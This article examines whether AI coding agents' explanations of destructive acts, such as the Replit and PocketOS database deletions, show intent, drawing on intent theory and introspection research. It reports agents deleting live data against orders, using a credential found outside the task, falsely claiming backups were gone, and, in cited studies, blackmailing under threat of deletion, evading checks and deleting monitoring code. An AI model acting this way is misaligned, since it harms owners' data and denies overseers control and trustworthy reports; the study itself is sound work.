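# AI agents' explanations of their own harmful actions as evidence of intent

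## What AI agents have said after causing harm

Since 2025, a number of owners of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer system for someone, have published cases in which an agent deleted a database or a folder holding months of work that nobody had asked it to delete. Several of those owners asked the agent why. One agent wrote that it had panicked, another that it had been careless, and a third that it had guessed wrong about what a command would do. Owners and journalists disagree about whether such answers help determine if the harm was an accident, a side effect that the agent foresaw and accepted, or something it was trying to bring about.

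A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives, one word or part of a word at a time. An agent is a language model connected to tools. A surrounding program runs the commands in the model's output and adds the results to the text that the model continues from, so a line of output can open a file or erase a disk. The model can draw only on what it learned in training and on the text in its context window, which is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The context window normally holds the owner's instructions, the files the agent has opened, the results of earlier commands and the agent's own earlier replies.

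A transcript is the stored record of an agent's session, in order. Many models also write out intermediate steps before or while they act, and this recorded reasoning, or chain of thought, is part of the transcript if the product keeps it. An agent gives an after-the-fact explanation, such as "I panicked", once the damage is done, usually in reply to a question. Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, an online community of machine-learning engineers, was using an agent to help move a website. According to The Blaze's *Rogue AI's sudden disobedience wipes companies' data*, the agent wrote "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy", naming the command that tears down everything a configuration file keeps track of. The agent wrote this before the deletion, so it is not an after-the-fact explanation.

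### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build subscription software, was trying "vibe coding", which means describing an application in plain language and having an AI write the code. He used Replit, a browser-based platform. Its agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the technology news site The Stack. By the ninth day Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period when the code is not supposed to change. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes anyway and wiped a live database with records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

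Lemkin's question to the agent already contained most of the answer: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes, listed its violations point by point, and wrote of "a catastrophic error in judgment", as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. When Lemkin pressed for a reason, one reply said it had "panicked instead of thinking". According to Fortune, the supposed trigger was that queries to the database had come back empty. Lemkin also asked the agent to rate the disaster out of 100, and it answered 95. The day before the loss came to light, the agent had written an apology email at Lemkin's request, and he thought the email contained lies or half-truths.

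The agent's claim about recovering the data could be checked, and it was wrong. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores a project to an earlier saved state, would not work and that it had "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin recovered the data himself. SaaStr's post attributes the false claim to "deception and hallucination", but it also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so the agent may not have known that a rollback would work. The Stack was unsympathetic and pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature.

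Lemkin posted parts of the chat on X, but The Stack noted that he left out the precise prompts and the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the queries really came back empty, what the agent wrote just before it ran the destructive commands, or whether the agent or Lemkin first used the word "panicked".

### The PocketOS "confession"

Nine months later, an agent gave a much longer statement after a similar loss at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the agent, a coding assistant called Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

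According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, a conflict over the keys or passwords that one system uses to access another, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorises one program to give commands to another, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. A single command then deleted the production database, the live one that customers depended on, and its backups in nine seconds. By Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of them.

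Crane asked the agent why it had done this and printed the full reply. The agent begins by quoting what was apparently one of its instructions, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and admits that it guessed, assuming that the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" without checking or reading Railway's documentation. It then quotes a second rule, against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user has not requested (git is the standard tool for tracking versions of code), and says that deleting a volume is far worse than any of those. "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch," it continues. It ends with a list of its failings under the heading "I violated every principle I was given". The reply never mentions the search for the token, which looks like the most deliberate step in Crane's narrative.

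Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed the command and the stray token but disagreed with Crane about the circumstances. Crane had complained that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account-wide access, though he granted that Railway's procedure for creating tokens made it easy to choose the wrong kind. Crane had believed that the backups were gone, but Railway kept separate copies offsite, and the method the agent used had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. When critics accused Crane of giving the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The outage lasted more than thirty hours, according to Farrant (2026) in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database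 in 9 seconds*, and Crane confirmed on the Monday that the data was back.

### Two later cases

In September 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted his live files. He had given it eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock-options data and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went well. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. The old mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to somewhere else on the disk. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, they pointed back to the live files. The agent wrote its own cleanup script, which followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live work, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The deletion also damaged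 the stored history that git would have needed to restore them. The agent then posted a message, apparently without being asked, that began "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something", and went on to describe the damage. The developer has since deleted his post, in which he admitted that he had not been backing up his work properly.

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, published a warning after using Claude to renumber pages and losing a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his current syllabus, which he later recovered through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude's reply to him: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness". The second sentence gives a cause, but whatever its value as a diagnosis, it came in a message that was also trying to placate Baude.

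### Panic, carelessness, misunderstanding and broken rules

The explanations in these cases fall into a few kinds. The Replit agent said it panicked, meaning that a passing state supposedly overrode its instructions. Other explanations cite a misunderstanding, or false belief about the facts, such as the PocketOS agent's guess that the deletion would stay within staging. Vanlightly's *Remediation* discusses a purer example of misunderstanding from July 2025, in which an agent ran a series of commands to move files, assumed they had all succeeded, and kept working without knowing the real state of the disk. Vanlightly describes the agent as ending up "confused and apologetic".

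Carelessness is vaguer, because it refers only to a standard of attention that the agent failed to meet, not to a particular state or belief. The September deletion has a more exact cause, which a programmer can find in the script. The safeguard covered the junctions themselves but not the folders nested beneath them. An August 2026 incident also has a cause that can be found in the code, without testimony from the agent. An agent was testing safeguards against accidental deletion for a developer named Sebastien Guillemot when it deleted his home directory, which held 700 GB of data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the test correctly flagged the directory as dangerous, but the cleanup step then erased it because the test and the cleanup used the same variable name.

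Some agents have quoted the rules they admitted breaking. The Replit agent repeated the order that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and the PocketOS agent quoted its instructions before saying it had violated all of them. Crane checked the PocketOS agent's quotations and found them consistent with Cursor's published instructions and with his own project's rules. It is less clear that the rules covered what the agent did. The rule about destructive commands concerns git, but the agent had sent a deletion request to a cloud provider, and its reply applied the rule by analogy.

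A single statement can also contain explanations that suggest different things about intent. If the PocketOS agent did guess that only staging was at risk, it destroyed the live data by accident. But in the same reply it said "I decided to do it on my own", which makes the deletion of the volume deliberate. These explanations support very different headlines, but both can be true, since an agent can set out to delete one thing and destroy another.

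### How owners and journalists read the answers

Most readers took the statements as admissions. Crane called his agent's statement a confession and wrote, "This is the agent on the record, in writing." Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* put "then confesses" in its headline, and Cape Argus (2026), a South African newspaper, repeated Crane's phrase "a written confession". The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* described the case as extraordinary because the agent had "explained its own failure". A year earlier, the headline of SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) had stated the Replit agent's panic as fact. Lemkin spoke of "rogue" and "deceptive" behaviour, and Gil repeated both words in Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*.

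People who accepted the PocketOS reply as an admission disagreed about what the agent had admitted. The Blaze wrote that the agent knew it had disobeyed everything it had ever been told. The reply doesn't contain that claim. It lists violations but doesn't include anything about whether the agent had the rules in view when it sent the command. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* inferred that the agent had put solving the task ahead of the company's survival. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in its AI incidents monitor, describes a mistaken deletion by an agent "misinterpreting a routine task".

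A few people rejected the idea that these statements were confessions. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* objected that "a chatbot can't actually confess to anything", and its writer added that so forceful a confession would make him worry that the mistake was his own. Lemkin partly shared this view. He told Fortune that all AIs "lie", and that if he could do it again he would challenge the agent's report about the database instead of relying on it. He does not seem to have applied the same doubt to the agent's claim that it had panicked.

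### What turns on the answer

If the harm was an accident, the remedy is to change what the agent is allowed to access and what it knows about those systems. Nearly all the effort went into changes of this kind. Replit separated development databases from live ones, gave its agent access to documentation it had lacked, and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Railway made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through its dashboard already were. Crane wanted more, including confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself and backups stored on a separate volume from the data they protect. These measures are sensible even if the agent intended harm, because they also limit deliberate damage.

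If an agent sought a harm, or foresaw and accepted it, that would be evidence about the agent's policy, which is the trained model's disposition to act across all the situations it might meet, including the one at PocketOS. The same trained model runs in many products, under other owners and with other permissions. If it tends to search for credentials when a task stalls, it has that tendency in all of them, and a repair at one cloud provider, such as an undo button, does not remove it. The company that trained the model would then have to change it or restrict its use, and other owners would have reason to worry before anything went wrong on their own machines.

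In his post, Crane blames Cursor and Railway at length but leaves the model's own responsibility for "a story I'll write separately". Abdelwahab addressed it briefly, writing that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated". If he is right, the loss of the live data was an accident, but the agent's willingness to delete still deserves scrutiny, because a model that chooses deletion in a practice environment may also choose it where the data has no backup.

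## What an explanation would have to show about intent

An investigator can't tell from an agent's commands alone whether it intended the damage. Two agents can run the same deletion, one because it wanted the data gone and the other because it mistook the folder for rubbish. They differ in what they would have done if the circumstances had changed, and an after-the-fact explanation is evidence of intent only if it helps an investigator work out what the agent would have done.

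### Sought, knowingly accepted and accidental harm

Suppose an agent is running a long calculation for an engineer, and it deletes a folder that holds a colleague's only copy of her survey results. The agent sought the harm if destroying the results was its aim or a means to its aim. Perhaps the survey would have exposed an error in the calculation. In that case, if the engineer had already found the error, the agent would have left the folder alone, because deleting it would no longer have hidden anything. If a lock had protected the folder, the agent would have tried something else, such as altering the figures. (An agent that wanted the results destroyed for its own satisfaction would have deleted them even when it gained nothing else.)

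If the agent saw what the folder contained but only wanted the disk space, it knowingly accepted the harm. In that case, destroying the survey results was not part of its goal, so it would have deleted the folder even if the colleague had kept a second copy. If the folder had been locked, the agent would have looked for space elsewhere rather than for another way to destroy them.

The harm was accidental if the agent did not foresee it, for instance because it thought the folder held temporary files. If someone had told it what the folder contained, it would have stopped, or at least asked.

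Persistence is easy to misread as intent to harm, because an agent may be persisting only with its task. The PocketOS agent's search for a token shows that it was willing to work around an obstacle to finish its repair, but not whether it would have looked for another way to destroy customers' data if Railway had refused the command. An agent that merely accepts a harm can still cause it by a second route, if that route to its goal happens to do the same damage.

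Telling the agent about the harm and seeing whether it stops is also an imperfect test of whether it foresaw the harm. If it stops, it probably hadn't. If it continues, it may have known all along, or it may not have known and would not have cared. In the second case the harm was still an accident, even though the agent would have gone ahead had it known.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum by researchers who investigate such incidents, sorts bad actions into only two categories. An action is misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising. Harm that the system sought and harm that it knowingly accepted both count as misalignment, but they can need different remedies. The post imagines a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a filter that holds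 destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will get round the filter. A model could also have known what the code was for but deleted it only to make a program run faster. That model might look for another way to speed up the program, but it would have no reason to attack the monitoring again.

### Turning the tests into a definition

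Computer scientists have made the same idea exact. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it was guaranteed to lead to the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

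Some invented numbers show how this works. Say the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the fire costs him 2 in effort and risk, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 8 and doing nothing is worth 0. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10, which beats 8, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0, and he would still light the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, although he knew that he would. Writing U for the value to the agent, *a* for the action it took, *a′* for an alternative and *o* for the outcome, the condition is:

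U(*a′*, with *o* guaranteed) ≥ U(*a*)

The definition needs a restriction to exclude side effects that accompany an intended result. An earlier version of the definition appears in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), which describes a man who plants a bomb to kill Rufus and also kills Sibella. He would not bother with the bomb if both deaths were certain anyway, yet he intended only Rufus's. Ward and colleagues therefore count only the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative as good as the chosen action.

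Under this definition, an agent also intends the means to its goal. Ward and colleagues' coffee-fetching robot intends to obtain the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. An agent that explains "I only wanted to finish the task" has therefore not denied intending the harm, which may have been one of the steps.

The word "intentional" often also covers harm that someone knowingly accepts without aiming at it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) notes that courts treat near-certain side effects as intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intended nor desired the harm. Treating knowingly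 accepted harm as a separate category avoids having to decide whether to call it intentional.

Agents can also have several reasons at once, none of which would be enough alone. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve another company's funding pitch. They also gave it a legal review revealing that this company's main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for example by adding a warning to the email for investors. Removing the ethical content from the documents cut this to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to around 3% only when the researchers removed several factors together. In the justifications it gave while acting, the model endorsed many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited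 most often, so an explanation can list real reasons and still mislead about which of them mattered.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

Investigators can't read a language model's values directly, so they have to work from its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals the same intentions as an agent's own beliefs and values would, provided that the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it still finds the best action when its circumstances change. Language models often fail to do that. If a model doesn't find a second way to cause a harm, it may not have wanted the harm, or it may only have lacked the skill to find one.

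The Alignment Forum post describes an investigation that runs into this difficulty. Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, had to save a small change to a code library, but an automatic checker blocked it because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs the model used a workaround that violated its instructions, and its recorded reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". The model used fewer workarounds when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When the researchers asked in the third person whether the errors should be fixed, it never advised against fixing them, as it sometimes would be expected to do if it had misunderstood the task.

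The researchers also tested whether the model knew that the developer would disapprove of the workaround. They let it choose how broadly a reviewer would examine its work, expecting a model that knew this to prefer a narrow review that would miss the workaround. It did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after doing the job properly. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that the model might have recognised the test or been confused by it.

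### Why people's own accounts count

People can usually find out what someone was trying to do by asking them, without experiments like these. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a person who acts intentionally knows what they are doing "without observation". Someone filling a kettle for tea doesn't need to watch their own hands to know what they are doing, and if a friend asks "Why?", they already have an answer.

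Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, recounts Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and lists what he puts in his basket. If a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. The shopper's list is good evidence of what he meant to buy because it guided the shopping.

Philosophers disagree about how far this knowledge extends. Donald Davidson gave the counterexample of a man who is trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes and doesn't know whether he is succeeding. Paul argues in *How We Know What We're Doing* that people infer what they are doing from their intentions, which are not beliefs about what they are doing. Even on that view, the speaker starts from the intention, which an observer lacks. This advantage is limited, since psychologists have found that people often misreport their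 reasons.

An agent answering questions about a deletion could be reporting what it intended or inferring it from the record. It has the transcript in its context window, so it can write a plausible account of the commands as an outsider could. For its answer to have more authority than an outsider's, whatever led to the command would also have to shape the answer. Researchers call a report introspective if it depends on the internal state itself, and not only on text that anyone could read. Wording such as "I guessed" or "I panicked" doesn't show whether a report is introspective.

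People also have a continuous memory that connects an act to a later account of it. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots, as far as we know, don't experience personal events that they could later seem to remember. An agent has the transcript, which may be more accurate than any human memory about which commands ran and in what order, but may not contain the agent's reasons. An owner could paste the same transcript into a different company's model, tell it that the actions were its own, and probably get a fluent explanation from that model too.

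People who lie can also lose a job or a friend over it. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) point out in *Chatbot apologies* that accepting an apology presupposes someone who is accountable and can credibly commit to doing better. An agent faces no comparable loss when its owner catches it in a falsehood, and it may start the next session with no record of what it promised. The company that trains the model can penalise false reports during training, which might make the model's explanations more honest, but an owner can't tell from an apology whether this worked.

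### Whether "panic" and "mistake" can describe a model

Pantsar and Fabry object to describing chatbot errors with terms from human psychology. They argue that a metaphor helps only if the familiar thing is clear, resembles the new thing closely enough, and has parts that can be matched to the new thing's parts. They think "hallucination" fails all three tests because researchers disagree about what hallucinations are, there is no evidence that chatbots have conscious perceptions, and writing text is an action rather than a perception.

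A sceptic could extend Pantsar and Fabry's argument to panic, which they don't discuss. In a person, panic involves fear that disrupts attention and judgement, so the sceptic would want evidence of something comparable in a coding agent before saying that it panicked. Even "error" may suggest too much, because a program that gives a false answer hasn't necessarily malfunctioned. A system built on patterns in text will be right most of the time and wrong some of the time. Pantsar and Fabry suggest calling these failures "issues".

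A functional view uses mental words such as "panic" for whatever plays the same part in producing an agent's behaviour as the mental state plays in a person's. In one version, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, an observer predicts a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly defines motivations as simple factors that help explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. On this reading, "panic" could name a real cause. If unexpected errors made an agent more likely to run drastic commands without checking, in many different tasks, and removing the errors made it less likely, an engineer could test for this "panic" and try to reduce it without deciding whether the agent felt anything. "I misunderstood" is even simpler to test, because someone can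 correct the false assumption it refers to and see whether the behaviour changes.

Pantsar and Fabry reject a related argument because being able to describe a chatbot as having intentions doesn't mean that it has them. That seems right, but an investigator who wants to know whether an agent will delete something again can learn a lot from the functional reading. That reading requires evidence from behaviour, and the agent's use of the word "panicked" is not enough. The Alignment Forum post adds that one circuit in a model could drive an action while another represents a negative judgement of it, in which case "did it know this was wrong?" may not have a single answer.

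### How much a statement should change a belief

A statement can be informative even if nobody sincerely meant it, much as a cough can be evidence of an illness. What matters is how much more often it occurs under one hypothesis than under another. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(statement given sought) / P(statement given accidental)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the agent would make the statement if it had sought the harm, divided by the probability that it would make the same statement if the harm had been an accident. An investigator multiplies their earlier odds that the agent sought the harm by this ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

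The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an investigator has ruled out knowingly accepted harm and thinks it equally likely that the agent sought the harm or caused it by accident. If agents apologise in 95% of cases where they sought the harm and 97% of cases where it was an accident, the ratio is 0.95/0.97, or about 0.98, and an apology lowers the investigator's belief that the agent sought the harm from 50% to about 49.5%. Now suppose the agent instead makes a more specific statement, perhaps naming a purpose that the deletion served, and that agents do this in 60% of sought cases and 10% of accidental ones. The ratio is 6, and the belief rises from 50% to about 86%.

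The investigator's initial estimate also matters. The Alignment Forum post argues that observers should begin by doubting claims of misalignment, because researchers have found benign explanations for so many alarming cases. An investigator who started at 1% would reach only about 6% after hearing the same specific statement.

Current chatbots apologise so readily that an apology probably has a ratio close to 1. Magnus and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon and then asked why it had assumed that the surgeon was a man. The question was mild, but Gemini apologised and blamed "a subconscious bias on my part". Magnus and colleagues allow that apologies could carry information if a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, or refused to apologise when it had done nothing wrong.

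The ratio also depends on the question. When Lemkin asked the Replit agent whether it had deleted the database without permission, "yes" was a likely answer whatever had led to the deletion. Asking again and getting the same answer adds little, because the agent can still read its first answer, so the two aren't independent. A statement can also distinguish between some categories but not others. If agents rarely say "I knew the folder held live data" falsely, the statement is evidence against an accident, but it doesn't show whether the agent wanted the data destroyed or just didn't mind.

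To estimate these probabilities, researchers need cases in which they already know the cause. Real incidents rarely provide such cases, and many experiments don't either. *Model Incrimination* studied six test environments in which models behaved in worrying ways. It had no independent record of the models' true motives and relied on agreement between separate experiments.

### The cause of one act and the general policy

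An explanation can give the true cause of a particular act without showing what the policy is generally disposed to do. Ward and colleagues describe a man, Louis, who plans to kill his uncle. While driving to his uncle's house, he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. If Louis told the police "I was nervous and lost control", he would be giving the true cause of the accidental death but leaving out that he had been on his way to commit a murder.

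An agent's explanation of a harmful act can be accurate but incomplete. "I thought the folder was temporary" may correctly explain one deletion, even if the agent would still have deleted the folder had it known what was inside. An investigator can find the cause of a single act by changing details of the incident and seeing when the behaviour stops, but has to test the agent in a wider range of situations to learn about its general policy.

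In a test described in the Alignment Forum post, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed that instruction, the rate fell to 18%. A model that blamed the instruction for its blackmail would be partly right, but its explanation would not account for the blackmail that occurred without the instruction.

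A statement can also be informative about the policy without explaining any particular act. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* reports an experiment in which researchers trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas. They then retrained the copies on correct or secure examples. The harmfulness of the models' outputs, their stated harmful intent and their ratings of their own harmfulness all rose after the first training and fell after the second, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. The researchers could not tell whether the models were introspecting or had picked up a new self-description along with the bad behaviour. Either way, a high rating would give an owner reason to be careful with the model, but it would not explain why the model had deleted a particular folder.

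## How the explanation is produced and how it can be made up

When an owner types "Why did you do that?", the agent's software adds the question to the end of the session's text and sends all of it to the model. The model produces its reply the same way it produced the damaging command. It scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. No separate component looks up the reason for the earlier command. Sarkar's *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) describes producing an explanation as "simply another execution of the language model".

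### What the model has to work with

The text that the model receives may include the deletion command but not the reasoning behind it. Some products drop a model's recorded reasoning after each turn, and some replace the early part of a long session with a summary so that the rest fits in the context window. An owner who restores the data before questioning the agent may also accidentally erase the conversation in which the deletion took place. According to Replit's quick-start guide, quoted in The Stack, a rollback undoes "any database changes and AI conversation context".

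The model can also draw on what remains of its earlier computation. As it processes each token, it calculates numbers layer by layer, and a mechanism called attention lets it use the numbers from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The software usually caches these numbers to avoid recalculating them. They are the only direct trace of the computation behind the command, and they may contain information that the model never put into words. If they encoded the folder as temporary when the agent deleted it, that information could still be there when the owner asks.

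Closing the session doesn't necessarily destroy this trace. Shkolnikov points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) that the tokens a model has processed determine its internal state. The same model will therefore calculate essentially the same numbers again from exactly the same text. It can't do so if the product has cut out the reasoning or shortened the session to a summary. A different model, including a newer version of the same product, calculates its own numbers from the transcript, which don't show what happened inside the first model.

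In a new session without the transcript, the model has neither the text nor the trace, but it usually answers anyway. The AI Weirdness post *chatgpt will apologize for anything* describes telling ChatGPT that a month earlier it had urged the writer's startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologised for the advice, though it had never given it.

### Why the answer is so often an apology

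After a model learns to continue text, companies train it further on people's judgements of its replies. Someone who has just lost their files will probably prefer a reply that accepts the blame to one that argues, so this training can favour apology whatever caused the loss. The user's question also often contains what the model then apologises for, as Lemkin's did.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models each choose the better of two responses and give their reasons. In one version, Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false account in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33%. In another version, Wu described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time. These models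 could usually correct a false statement about what they had done but rarely resisted disapproval, and an angry owner's question may contain both.

When a model did accept the false account, it could immediately produce reasons for it. The model DeepSeek-V3 had dismissed one response as "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was told that it had preferred that response, it praised the response as "focused, clear, and relevant".

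Wu also tried removing the reasons from the model's first answer, leaving only the letter of its choice. DeepSeek-R1, a related model, then accepted 51.7% of the false accounts, up from 1.5%. Only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse, although Wu's abstract presents the surge as general. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six hardly ever accepted a false account in either condition. Losing its earlier reasoning can therefore make an agent more open to a false suggestion, but the effect varies by model. Even the models that resisted may only have looked up the letter, which any reader of the transcript could have done.

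### Different reasons from the same record

The software usually picks each token partly at random, favouring those with higher scores, so the same transcript can lead to different explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's reply would blame panic 40% of the time, a misunderstanding 35% and carelessness 25%. If its owner makes three copies of the session and asks each one the same question, the chance that they don't all give the same reason is:

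1 − (0.40³ + 0.35³ + 0.25³) ≈ 0.88

All three copies have the same record of the deletion. The owner could set the software to always pick the highest-scoring token. Every copy's explanation would then probably be panic, but this would not make panic any more likely to be the cause.

Chance can also affect the act. Shkolnikov showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether the log recorded more than five. He measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" before the software picked a word. In most of the cases like this that he tested, the software's settings ruled out the false answer. In the rest, about one answer in five was false, and some of these false answers came from models that had scored the true answer higher.

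An agent could delete something in the same way, if the software randomly picked a command that the model had scored below a safer one. Only chance would then explain why this run ended in a deletion and another didn't, though the agent would probably give a reason if asked. The model's policy would still deserve attention, because a model that gives a destructive command a small probability will sometimes run that command if enough people use the model.

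### The argument that asking is a mistake

Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, argued in *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (August 2025) that asking a chatbot about its own mistakes rarely works. He cited the Replit agent, which had falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible, and Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had just had its X account briefly suspended.

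Grok gave users different answers when they asked why X had suspended it. According to Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), it told some that the reason was its statement that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. At other times it blamed technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, or users who had reported incorrect answers. It told a reporter that an update in July had loosened its filters. Futurism's *Grok Me This* reports that Grok also denied the suspension had happened and suggested that screenshots of it were fabricated. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok didn't know the reason. X gave no official explanation, so people outside the company can't tell which of Grok's answers, if any, was right.

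Edwards argued that a chatbot is a program producing text to fit a prompt, not a person looking back on what happened. It can't inspect its own training, and it often has no information about the software around it, such as filters or permissions. Its claims about its own abilities come from its training text or from information the product gives it. Edwards added that a worried question tends to draw a reply that confirms the worry. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, had gone further in One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You in Three Simple Steps*. He asked a chatbot for the chess ratings of fantasy characters, and when he asked how it had arrived at them, it answered with nonsense. He wrote that such questions "guarantee a lie".

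An investigator of a deletion wants to know what led the model to its output. The PocketOS agent made a claim about this when it said it had assumed the deletion would stay within staging. Edwards's examples don't quite test such claims, because in both a chatbot filled a gap in its knowledge of the outside world. Whether Replit could restore a database was a fact about the platform, and the agent lacked the platform's documentation. X suspended Grok's account, so the reason was never in Grok's own computation.

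Mollick's version also goes beyond what the mechanics of a reply can establish. The mechanics show that a model can answer without access to the causes, but not that it always does. Sarkar's title is equally absolute, but he argues only that a model's explanation can't reflect its earlier computation if information about that computation isn't accessible to it. The numbers in the cache are at least partly accessible. Only experiments can settle whether models use them to answer questions about themselves, and some researchers have tested this by altering the cached trace of an intention.

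Shkolnikov ran a simpler experiment, in which he knew whether there was anything to report. He told the two models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. When he asked what they had chosen, the models named an option anyway, and their answers were spread over all ten. When he repeated the game with the choice written into the text beforehand, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. They also repeated any reason he had supplied for the choice in advance, and otherwise made one up to fit the option they had named.

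If an agent wrote "this folder looks temporary" before deleting the folder, and that line is still in the transcript, its later explanation can repeat a reason that preceded the deletion. But an investigator can read the same line, so the explanation adds little. Shkolnikov's experiment doesn't show whether a model can also recover a reason it never wrote down.

### Confabulation in people

People also give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. Psychologists call this confabulation when the account is plausible and the speaker isn't trying to deceive anyone. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when they explained their choice by the quality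 of the stockings, and when the researchers asked whether position could have affected them, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain themselves by working out what a sensible reason would be, much as an onlooker would.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they called choice blindness. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many described what they liked about a face they had turned down.

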